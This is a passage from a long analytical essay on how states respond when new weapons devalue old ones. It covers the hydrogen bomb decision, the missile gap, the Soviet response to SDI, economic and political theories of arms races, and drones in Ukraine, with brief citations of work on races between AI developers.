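All eight members present at the General Advisory Committee's meeting advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in their report of 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it, in effect a voluntary pause with no end date. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, which would have been a negotiated pause. They thought the United States would probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

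They objected partly on moral grounds, because a weapon this large could only be for killing civilians on a vast scale. They also argued that the United States could safely go without the Super, because its large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one and used it.

The committee's figures show how far a Super would have devalued an atomic bomb. It expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

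100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100

Measured by the area it could destroy, an atomic bomb would be worth between a twentieth and a hundredth of a Super. That is a much larger loss of value than any estimate for pre-dreadnoughts, except the claim that they became worthless. However, few targets covered hundreds of square miles, and the committee was unsure whether the Super would do more damage per dollar.

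The committee would have paused work on the new weapon while speeding up production of atomic bombs. It wanted the government to study building more plants and reactors, and to work harder on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

Truman approved the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build one. Soviet leaders had known about the American research since about 1946, and a conference at a Soviet weapons laboratory had recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949. Beria did not act on the recommendation then because he was preoccupied with the atomic test. Within days of Truman's public announcement, Beria asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

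It is unclear how long the Soviet Union would have waited if Truman had accepted the committee's advice. Holloway says that nothing happened until the announcement, while Peierls writes that Kurchatov began work on the new weapon as soon as he had tested the atomic bomb. Either way, the announcement gave Beria his reason to fund the new weapon.

### Who was first, and by how much

In the table, a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the force of a million tons. A two-stage bomb uses the energy of an atomic explosion to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. All very large bombs work this way.

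| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | 10 megatons | Two-stage, but far too heavy for an aircraft |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | 400 kilotons | Layers of fusion fuel and uranium in a single stage |
| March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Two-stage, with solid fuel that suited a usable bomb |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |
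| May 1956 | United States | About 4 megatons | First American two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet lag in developing hydrogen bombs depends on which event is measured. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device nine months after the United States did, but its first two-stage device three years after the first American one. It dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States did, although the United States already had usable hydrogen bombs in stock by then.

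The three-year lag for the hydrogen bomb, unlike the lag for the atomic bomb, arose mostly because Soviet designers didn't have the two-stage idea. The materials were on their way, since Stalin's decrees of 1950 had ordered production of lithium-6, the special fuel. Fuchs had given the designers only an early American concept that turned out not to work. They did not know how powerful the 1952 American test had been, and were not even sure that it was thermonuclear. Both countries tested the idea about twenty months after finding it. American designers had it in early 1951, and their Soviet counterparts found it in the spring of 1954, after the second big American test.

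The physicist Herbert York, a former head of an American weapons laboratory, later concluded that the overruled committee had been basically right (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). The tests give his view some support. In November 1952, the United States also exploded a pure atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested nine months later. Until late 1955, improved atomic bombs would have matched the Soviet stockpile. After that, a United States without two-stage bombs would have had to catch up, but it would have had thousands of atomic bombs to protect it while it did.

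Hydrogen bombs raised the destructive power of the American stockpile from about 70 megatons in 1953 to thousands of megatons in 1957. Holloway cites a Russian study which found that the United States could not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs it had in 1953, but that by 1957 it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. The United States kept making atomic bombs because they were still useful as triggers for hydrogen bombs and against smaller targets.

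### Sputnik and the missile gap

Early long-range missiles could miss by several kilometres, so destroying a target would take a hydrogen bomb rather than a less powerful atomic bomb. In 1955, once American designers expected warheads that were both powerful and light, the government gave top priority to Atlas, its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Two years later, the Soviet Union used its own ICBM, the R-7, to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

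| Event | Soviet Union | United States | Who was behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM flies its full range | August 1957 | November 1958 | United States, by 15 months |
| First satellite | October 1957 | January 1958 | United States, by 4 months |
| First ICBM in service | January 1960 | September 1959 | Soviet Union, by 4 months |
| First submarine with 16 long-range missiles | November 1967 | December 1959 | Soviet Union, by 8 years |

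Atlas was well advanced before Sputnik, so the American lag is weak evidence of how fast the United States could respond to a surprise. But the public saw a Soviet lead, and after Sputnik American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 ICBMs in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of this "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

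Although the Soviet Union appeared to be racing ahead, it had built only a handful of launchers. The R-7 worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because it needed an enormous launch site and hours of preparation. Soviet planners preferred to wait for a more practical missile, the R-16. In October 1960, an explosion during preparations for the R-16's first launch killed dozens of people, and the missile did not enter service until late 1961.

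American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite, which covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier flights combined. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States by then had dozens of ICBMs and 80 missiles on submarines.

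The correction to estimates of Soviet missile strength came too late to stop the United States from speeding up its own programmes. After Sputnik the navy had brought forward its Polaris submarines by several years, and the air force had begun Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM that crews could launch within minutes. Kennedy ordered more of both in March 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters that there was no missile gap. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning, though he still thought the decision to build it had been reasonable.

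American analysts underestimated Soviet progress in 1949 and overestimated it after 1957, and both errors led the United States to build more. When a rival succeeds earlier than forecast, the shock discredits the forecasters, who then have good reason to allow a wider margin for error next time. If that margin is too wide, the leading country builds against weapons that do not exist. Secrecy makes this worse, because analysts who cannot see what a rival has built must estimate what it could build. Missiles also take years to produce, so governments have to order them before better information arrives.

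The Soviet Union then had a real gap to close. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to close it cheaply by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach the United States, but he had to withdraw them. His government then decided to match the American numbers, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that it had no specific targets in mind for them. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans would not treat them as equals unless they matched those numbers.

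### Bombers and fighters lose out to missiles

Long-range ballistic missiles devalued older weapons. A fighter could not intercept an ICBM, and a slow bomber might not get off the ground before one arrived. In 1959 the United States cancelled the F-108, a very fast fighter, and reduced the B-70 supersonic bomber to a prototype. The air force declared its only wing of Snark cruise missiles operational in February 1961, and a month later President Kennedy ordered the missiles scrapped as obsolete.

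Bombers that were already paid for were worth keeping even when developing new ones made little sense. The United States built its last B-52 in 1962 and has never stopped using the aircraft, partly because crews could take off on a warning and turn back if the warning proved false.

Britain cut its aircraft programmes earlier and then waited much longer for a replacement. In April 1957, four months before the R-7 flew its full range, the government announced that it was abandoning a supersonic bomber and probably would not need a fighter more advanced than the one it was developing. It was short of money as well as worried about missiles. It planned to replace its bombers with a British missile, Blue Streak, but cancelled that in 1960 because a Soviet attack could destroy it on the ground. It then chose an American missile, which the United States cancelled in 1962. A British submarine with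 American Polaris missiles first went on patrol in 1968, eleven years after the 1957 announcement, and the old bombers carried Britain's nuclear weapons in the meantime.

Khrushchev also tried to use missiles to save money on his other forces. In December 1959 he proposed to his high command that the armed forces be cut, and the following month he announced a reduction of 1.2 million men. He suspended the reductions in 1961, when he confronted the West over Berlin and needed soldiers as well as missiles to put pressure on the city.

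### The Soviet response to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a system to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. A 1972 treaty strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. If the system had worked, it would have devalued the largest part of the Soviet nuclear stockpile. The programme, called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", never got beyond research, so the Soviet Union was responding to an advance that might not happen.

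Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructed the Soviet response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. The Soviet Union hardly responded at first. The commission that oversaw weapons production planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned SDI. Soviet scientists had already closed their own missile-defence laser programme in 1978, when it failed. An official study under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

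Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic than the scientists, because an American programme gave them a good reason to ask for money. On 15 July 1985, almost 28 months after Reagan's speech, the leadership approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based defences and SK-1000 for space-based weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case it was needed, and neither programme committed the Soviet Union to deploying anything.

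Most of the Soviet projects that appeared to be a response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were older than it. Work on Skif, a laser to attack satellites from orbit, had begun in 1976. Its designers still had no suitable laser, so the leadership ordered them to launch a mock-up. The SK-1000 programme even included the Mir space station and nearly every other Soviet spacecraft and launcher, probably because being part of the programme helped to protect their budgets.

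Arms-control talks weakened the case for such projects. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on limits to space testing at Reykjavik in October 1986. After that, a Soviet weapon test in orbit would have been embarrassing, and the authorities cancelled the Skif mock-up's main experiments in February 1987. The spacecraft flew that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped. Podvig found no evidence that research on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987. D-20's main project, a defence of Moscow, continued more slowly.

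Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Soviet leadership asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it, and in the summer of 1987 it approved the resulting plans. One programme would help missiles get through the defence. Engineers could shorten the engine burn, when a missile was easiest to see, or spin the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied giving one large missile eight second stages, which would present a defender with eight targets early in the flight. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would destroy American satellites.

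Kontseptsiya-R was expected to cost about a twentieth as much as D-20 and less than a hundredth as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the saving, because SK-1000's total included much of the ordinary space programme, but the expected saving over D-20 was still large. Most of its countermeasures also relied on proven technology, while the beam weapons needed breakthroughs that Soviet scientists had already failed to make.

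Countermeasures also fitted the production schedule. Soviet factories were in the middle of replacing one generation of missiles and would start on the next in about the mid-1990s, early enough to counter any American system. The Soviet Union could wait, so it never made the missile improvements in the plan. Podvig thinks having the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to drop their objections to SDI and sign the December 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles.

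Podvig found no sign that SDI added substantially to Soviet military spending, which contradicts the popular view that it forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. He also argues that it made arms control harder. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The Kataev papers are strong evidence about which weapons the Soviet Union paid for, but weaker evidence about what Gorbachev privately feared. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable.

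By 1990 three anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests. Two were ground-launched anti-satellite weapons. One entered service in April 1991 and was retired two years later, and the other's interceptor flew once. The third project, Albatros, was a warhead that glided through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. It flew twice in 1990, and Russia revived it in 2004 in response to a newer American defence system. Its descendant, Avangard, entered service in December 2019.

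## Theories of when rivals quit, match or overtake, 1958–2019

Germany responded to Dreadnought by building faster, France went on laying down mixed-calibre ships, and the Soviet Union responded to the atomic bomb with a huge project to build its own. Political scientists and economists have several theories about which response to expect. Few concern stockpiles that suddenly lose their value, so applying them to that case takes some work.

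German battleship building is a good test of these theories, which should explain why Germany didn't quit after Dreadnought, why it sped up from 1908 and why it fell back after 1911. The 1905–07 gap in building came mostly from delays with designs, guns and turrets, so a theory that treats it as a loss of will is mistaken.

### Huntington on numbers and quality

In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished *quantitative races*, in which each side adds more of the weapons it already has, from *qualitative races*, in which each side replaces its weapons with new and better types.

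Huntington compared a quantitative race to a marathon, in which the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and stays there. He compared a qualitative race to a series of sprints, each from a new starting line. Every technical advance cancels part of the leader's advantage, so the rivals tend towards equality. He did not expect either side to keep a technical lead for long, because scientists working separately often solve the same problem at about the same time, and modern weapons take so long to produce that a rival can start producing its own before the leader has many.

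Huntington counted 63 British pre-dreadnoughts and 26 German ones, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. By 1908 Britain had authorised twelve dreadnoughts and Germany nine, a ratio of 1.3 to 1, so the change of type had cut the ratio by 45 per cent. The weaker power should therefore treat such an advance as an opportunity and step up its building. Germany did, and Huntington thought the new type let it aim for equality with Britain instead of a fleet that was merely dangerous to attack.

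Huntington's prediction of equality was less accurate. At the end of 1908 Germany had begun almost as many ships as Britain, but it then fell behind. Huntington argued that Britain could never have established a clear lead in dreadnoughts if Germany had introduced a "super-Dreadnought" in 1909. Britain introduced one itself that year, Orion, and its lead grew. A new type of weapon helps the weaker side catch up only if that side can start building soon after the leader, and Germany took about four years to follow Orion. If leaders often widened their margin through successive advances, Huntington's claim about equality would be wrong.

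Huntington also thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war. A quantitative race takes more and more money and men from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice, until war may seem no worse than continuing. A qualitative race mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. He pointed out that British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads replaced wooden ships. It fell again from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09.

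The second fall is weak evidence, because the Liberals had come to power wanting to spend less on arms. Germany's naval budget rose by more than a fifth with the 1908 law.

When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors classified the thirteen races he had listed, drawing on the judgments of Charles Fairbanks and others. Twelve were over by then. Four of the six purely quantitative races had ended in war, compared with one of the six that were at least partly qualitative. The support for Huntington's argument is weaker than these counts suggest, because the five races ended in only two wars, four in the Second World War and one in the First. The list also has the Anglo-German race petering out in 1912, two years before the countries fought each other.

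Huntington also argued that war becomes less likely the longer a race lasts. The editors found that races ending in war had lasted about five years on average, while those that petered out had lasted about twenty. But war cuts a race short, so this pattern would appear even if a race's length had no effect on the risk of war.

Huntington wrote that a power was probably about to go to war if it stopped innovating in a qualitative arms race and built more of its existing weapons. This warning sign would have misled an observer in 1907. France began building six battleships of the older mixed-calibre type in 1907 and 1908, but it did not intend to go to war.

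### What the leader has to lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Some of the profit from a new product only replaces profit the monopolist already earns from the old one. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

Suppose a fleet of a new type is worth 150. An incumbent whose old fleet is worth 100 gains 50 by replacing it, and a challenger whose old fleet is worth 40 gains 110. If the new fleet costs 80, only the challenger will build it. This is the logic behind Britain's old policy of letting France introduce the ironclad and then outbuilding the French.

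The example assumes that the incumbent's old fleet will still be worth 100 if the incumbent does nothing. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that a monopolist facing a possible competitor should compare innovating with letting the competitor innovate first. If the challenger's new ships would cut the value of the old fleet to 30, the incumbent gains 120 by going first, ten more than the challenger would. The incumbent has the stronger motive whenever a rival's advance would leave the old fleet worth less than 40.

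In a market, there is good reason to expect a monopolist to move before a newcomer does. The monopolist usually earns more than two competing firms would earn together, so it has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. This reasoning does not carry over well to navies. If only relative strength matters, Britain loses as much by going second as Germany gains by going first, so neither has the stronger motive to pre-empt, and who goes first depends largely on who can build first.

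Together, the two effects predict that an incumbent will wait until a rival is close to an advance, then hurry. Britain's behaviour in 1905 partly fits, since the Admiralty knew of foreign plans for all-big-gun ships. But Brooks's view that no rival was close counts against pre-emption, as does the evidence that Fisher mainly wanted to save money. If Admiralty papers showed that it expected no such ship abroad for years, that would rule out pre-emption as the explanation for Dreadnought. The replacement effect would be in doubt if incumbents often made their own stockpiles obsolete when no rival was close. Britain's Orion of 1909 might be an example, although the United States and Japan were moving to 14-inch guns.

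The replacement effect also predicts that Germany, with fewer old ships to lose, would take up the new type early and willingly. The emperor's approval of an all-big-gun design in March 1905 fits this prediction. Tirpitz's long attachment to smaller ships fits only if the canal and docks, built for smaller ships, count as part of what Germany stood to lose. If enlarging them costs 70 in the example, the challenger's gain drops from 110 to 40, less than the incumbent's 50.

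### When a laggard gives up

In the 1980s economists built models of patent races, in which firms spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start is sometimes enough to drive a rival out.

Imagine that two firms each spend 10 a year on research and make steady progress towards a patent worth 100. The leader needs five more years and the follower six. Finishing will cost the leader 50, so it has good reason to continue. The follower can see from the beginning that it would spend money for years and arrive too late, so it quits immediately, although it is only a year behind.

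Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner of a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. Which side wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

A follower has more reason to continue if it can *leapfrog* the leader, moving from behind to ahead before the leader can respond. In another invented race, the prize is again worth 100, and each attempt at a breakthrough costs 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of success. Any failure gives the leader time to finish, so a follower that is several steps behind needs several successes in a row and pays for another attempt only if the last one succeeded.

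| Successes needed to overtake | Chance of overtaking | Expected prize | Expected cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 16% | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 6.4 | 15.6 | −9.2 |

The follower keeps trying if it needs one or two successes but gives up if it needs three, because each extra step lowers its chance of winning and raises the expected cost. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower can leapfrog the leader if research has several stages or if firms cannot see how much their rivals are investing.

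Harris and Vickers allowed for uncertain progress in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows. Economists still build on these models. For example, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a shared risk of disaster to a race between AI firms.

At the end of 1906, Britain had begun five of the new capital ships and Germany none. The 1983 and 1985 models suggest that Germany would quit if it had no chance to leapfrog Britain. Germany did not quit, although Fisher said it had.

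The 1987 model fits better. It predicts that both sides ease off as the gap between them widens, and that the leader tries harder than the follower. Germany cut Britain's lead in ships begun from five at the end of 1906 to one at the end of 1908, and Britain then placed its largest order. By the end of 1913 the lead had grown to fourteen, and German starts had fallen from four or five a year to three. But British starts stayed at five to seven a year as the lead grew, and Germany began more ships than Britain in 1907 and 1908. Counting old battleships doesn't improve the fit, because Britain's lead was much larger by that measure and should have discouraged Germany more.

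A larger problem with these discouragement models is that a navy, unlike a firm racing for a patent, can benefit from coming second. A second-best fleet can still protect a coast or inflict heavy losses on an attacker, which was Tirpitz's original plan. The atomic bomb was very valuable to the Soviet Union even though it was the second country to build one. The models should work best where coming second is worth almost nothing.

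The best evidence for these models would be minutes of a meeting at which a government cancelled orders because it thought it could no longer catch up. Nothing like that explains the gap in German battleship building in 1905–07. Germany came closer to this kind of case in 1912, when it could not hope to match British building, but it also wanted the money for its army. A laggard that kept spending heavily on a race it expected to lose, with nothing to gain from second place, would count against the models.

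### Who can adopt a weapon and who can copy it

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out *adoption-capacity theory* in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations that need little reorganisation favour rich, established powers. Newcomers have a better chance when an innovation needs a lot of reorganisation, because large forces with settled habits and careers find it harder to change. States that cannot adopt an innovation may look for allies, stay neutral or find a way to counter it.

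Dreadnoughts were expensive but familiar, since admirals still commanded a line of battleships. The theory predicts that rich navies would follow Britain first and poorer ones later, which is roughly what happened. France is harder to explain because it was rich but laid down its first dreadnought after Russia, Italy and Austria-Hungary had. Its officers' attachment to medium guns might count as an organisational obstacle, but France also had practical reasons to wait.

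The theory better explains why Fisher failed to replace battleships with submarines and fast cruisers. His plan was supposed to be cheap, but it would have changed what most of the navy was for.

Adoption-capacity theory does not explain the German gap, because Germany already had the money and a navy organised to use dreadnoughts. The theory would be doubtful if poor navies regularly adopted expensive weapons before rich ones, or if long-established forces reorganised faster than new ones.

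Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become very difficult to copy, whereas Horowitz did not think that copying a particular piece of hardware was usually difficult. In their view, an imitator saves time and money only if it has laboratories, factories and skilled workers that can use a foreign design, which they call *absorptive capacity*, and if the innovator's practical knowledge leaks out before the weapon is obsolete.

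Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software code, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with each other in more ways, and engineers solve many of these problems through years of testing and cannot fully write down what they learn. Stolen plans are therefore incomplete, and they can also be useless without the right tools. The Soviet Union learned through spies how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but its own milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

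Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States made a material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s and later needed more, but it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's imitation of Dreadnought with China's imitation of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, designed to be hard to detect by radar. China seemed to have the easier task. Its economy grew by 3,092 per cent from 1991 to 2017, compared with 88 per cent for Germany's from 1890 to 1916. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia.

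Germany caught up in three to five years, according to the article, while China took much longer. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, after about two decades of work. The J-20 had weaker engines than the F-22 and, in the authors' judgment, a shape that radar could detect more easily. The article estimates that China saved only 14 to 20 per cent per aircraft. The prices it quotes, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still small for an imitator with so much help.

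The comparison is a little unfair to China. The article criticizes the J-20's engines, but the first German dreadnoughts had piston engines and were slower than Dreadnought. Germany had no turbine battleships in service until 1912, more than five years after Dreadnought. Comparing each country's first imperfect copy is fairer. Germany's entered service 34 months after the original and China's about twelve years after, so the difference is still large. The article's evidence ends in early 2019, when the J-20's intended engine was unfinished.

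Their account of the German gap is less convincing. They attribute it to a late start, saying that Germany ignored intelligence about Dreadnought and developed obsolete designs until late 1905, although it had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903. But the emperor had already approved an all-big-gun design in March 1905.

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Farley objected that Dreadnought and stealth were different kinds of innovation, because Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth needed new research. He considered precision-guided weapons a better modern comparison because they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more successfully than stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the kind of innovation matters, but less than the huge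 growth in complexity over 150 years.

Their two cases cannot settle this, because the older weapon was also the one made from existing technologies. The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful third case, since it depended on new research but was much less complex than a stealth fighter. With help from spies, the Soviet Union copied the American bomb in four years, most of which it spent on uranium and reactors. This suggests new research alone does not make a weapon slow to copy. Farley's explanation would gain support if China also quickly copied other complex weapons made from existing technologies. The complexity argument would fail if a country with little relevant experience matched a highly complex weapon within a few years. Gilli and Gilli expected military uses of AI to be difficult to copy too, because armed forces would have to fit the software into already complicated weapons.

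### Attacking before the balance shifts

A country that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it is still stronger. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why bargaining may fail to prevent such a war, even if both sides would be better off without it. The rising country can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. This is called a *commitment problem*.

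Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The declining country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 50 per cent chance in five years, when its rival has new weapons. Each side loses 10 by fighting. War today is therefore worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the declining country. In five years, its rival could expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and would not accept less in a settlement, so the declining country could keep at most 60, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

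The declining country has reason to fight only if the power it expects to lose is worth more than the combined costs of war. In the example, the shift is worth 30 and war costs 20. If the declining country's chances of winning fell only to 65 per cent, the shift would be worth 15, less than the cost of war, and a later settlement could leave it with as much as 75. The two sides can also avoid war if the rising country hands over enough immediately, or if they agree on limits that each can check.

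The relative-strength formula suggests that Britain's best chance to attack was just before the first German dreadnoughts were ready in 1909. There was talk of seizing the German fleet, and Germans worried about it, but Huntington writes that the British government never seriously considered a preventive attack. The theory can explain this, because Britain expected to stay ahead by building more ships and had improved its relations with France and Russia. Seizing the fleet would also have left Germany with its shipyards and gun factories, so it could have built replacements in a few years and would have had more reason to use them.

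The preventive motive fits some other cases more closely. Huntington writes that the United States began a naval programme in 1939 that would have ended Japan's superiority in the western Pacific, and he regards Japan's 1941 attack as partly preventive. He also thinks Egypt's purchases of Soviet weapons helped persuade Israel to attack in 1956. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a country that fears a rival's superintelligent AI.

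The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, although it alone had atomic bombs and expected to lose that monopoly. A defender of the theory can answer that the expected losses from war were too high. Inferring those losses from the absence of war would be circular, so the estimates have to come from documents written at the time. One is the secret 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that atomic bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union. A real counterexample would be a government that decided to wait even though it expected to win with few losses, thought it was about to lose its advantage for good and saw no acceptable bargain.

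## Drones and military AI against tanks, ships and aircraft, 2022–2026

A small attack drone needs little more than a frame, four motors, a camera and an explosive charge, whereas a battleship took about three years to build and needed a national arms industry. The American military's target price for one such drone in 2026 was about $5,000, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*, and 49 companies competed for its orders that summer. If responses to Dreadnought and the atomic bomb were delayed because the hardware was difficult to build, armed forces should have responded to drones much faster.

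Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022. The most common attack drone there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into its target while watching through its camera. Ukraine also uses remote-controlled boats full of explosives. Russia attacks cities with Iranian-designed Shahed drones, which are small, one-way propeller aircraft that carry a warhead.

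### Tanks, warships and helicopters

Tanks lost most of their value for massed attacks. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that cheap drones and near-constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in such attacks in Ukraine. Both armies adapted. Crews fixed cages and nets over their vehicles, and in 2024 some Russian tanks advanced under steel sheds so bulky that the turrets could barely turn. Other tanks stayed a few kilometres back and fired like artillery. Russia sent its infantry forward in small groups, sometimes on motorcycles, and Ukraine pulled its American Abrams tanks back from the front. Drones only partly explain these changes, because mines and artillery also stopped armoured attacks, and guided missiles had destroyed many Russian tanks before FPV drones were common.

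Armies elsewhere kept buying tanks. Poland ordered 180 South Korean tanks in 2022 and another 180 in 2025. In September 2023 the US Army cancelled a planned Abrams upgrade to design a lighter version with better built-in protection. An old tank is worth little for leading an assault across ground that drones watch, but a good deal more as a protected gun behind that ground, so no single value of d (the share of its worth that an old unit keeps) fits both uses.

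Russia's Black Sea Fleet responded to Ukrainian drones and missiles by moving ships away from its main base at Sevastopol. Ukraine had almost no warships, but it attacked the base with explosive drone boats in October 2022. In September 2023 its cruise missiles hit a submarine and a landing ship in dock there, then the fleet's headquarters. By early October Russia had moved several of its most valuable ships east to Novorossiysk. From there they could still fire cruise missiles at Ukraine but could no longer blockade its ports. Missiles contributed at least as much to this outcome as drones, since they had also sunk the fleet's flagship in 2022. Drone boats sank three more Russian ships in early 2024.

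American destroyers in the Red Sea did much better. From late 2023 they shot down drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and none of the destroyers was hit. Ships lost much of their value if they were in a harbour close to the enemy, but not if they had strong defences and room to manoeuvre.

The evidence on helicopters is mixed. Russia lost many early in the war, mostly to missiles. But in the summer of 2023 its Ka-52 attack helicopters destroyed Ukrainian armoured vehicles from beyond the reach of short-range air defences. Drones replaced helicopters most clearly in scouting, and the US Army gave this as a reason for cancelling a new helicopter.

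### The American scout helicopter

In February 2024 the US Army ended its Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft program after spending about $2.6 billion on it. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said in the Army's *Army announces Aviation Investment Rebalance* (2024) that the war in Ukraine had shown how fundamentally aerial reconnaissance had changed. The trade magazine FlightGlobal inferred that helicopter losses in Ukraine had worried the Army's leaders.

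Cost seems to have mattered more than drones in the Army's decision to cancel the FARA scout helicopter. Army officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that affordability was the main reason and that drones in Ukraine were a further consideration (*Future Vertical Lift*, March 2026). Buying FARA together with a new transport helicopter would have taken nearly the whole Army aviation budget. The Army had also concluded that FARA would scout only slightly better than other systems in development, at a much higher cost.

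Cancelling FARA and cutting two related programmes let the Army redirect about $7.3 billion over five years.

| New use | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| New and improved Black Hawk helicopters | 2.7 |
| Chinook helicopters | 2.0 |
| Other priorities of the defence secretary's office | 1.3 |
| Barracks | 1.0 |
| A new scout drone | 0.3 |

Crewed helicopters received 64 per cent of the money and the scout drone 4 per cent. The Army would have divided it differently if it had thought drones had made crewed helicopters obsolete. It therefore cancelled FARA mainly because of cost, and having a cheaper way to do one of FARA's jobs made the decision easier. Britain had a similar mixture of motives when it gave up a supersonic bomber in 1957.

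The war reduced the value of the Army's drones at least as clearly as that of its helicopters. In the same announcement, the Army retired two older drones, the Shadow and the Raven, as unfit for a modern battlefield. In June 2025 it also ended its new scout drone program because commercial firms were developing drones faster.

Drones later took over more of the work. By late November 2026 the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers launch from the ground or from larger aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Senators drafting the 2027 defence budget backed the Army's plan to buy fewer Black Hawk and Apache helicopters but added money for six Chinooks, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Picks Eight Finalists For Drone Dominance’s Reusable Bomber Competition*.

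### A new version every few weeks

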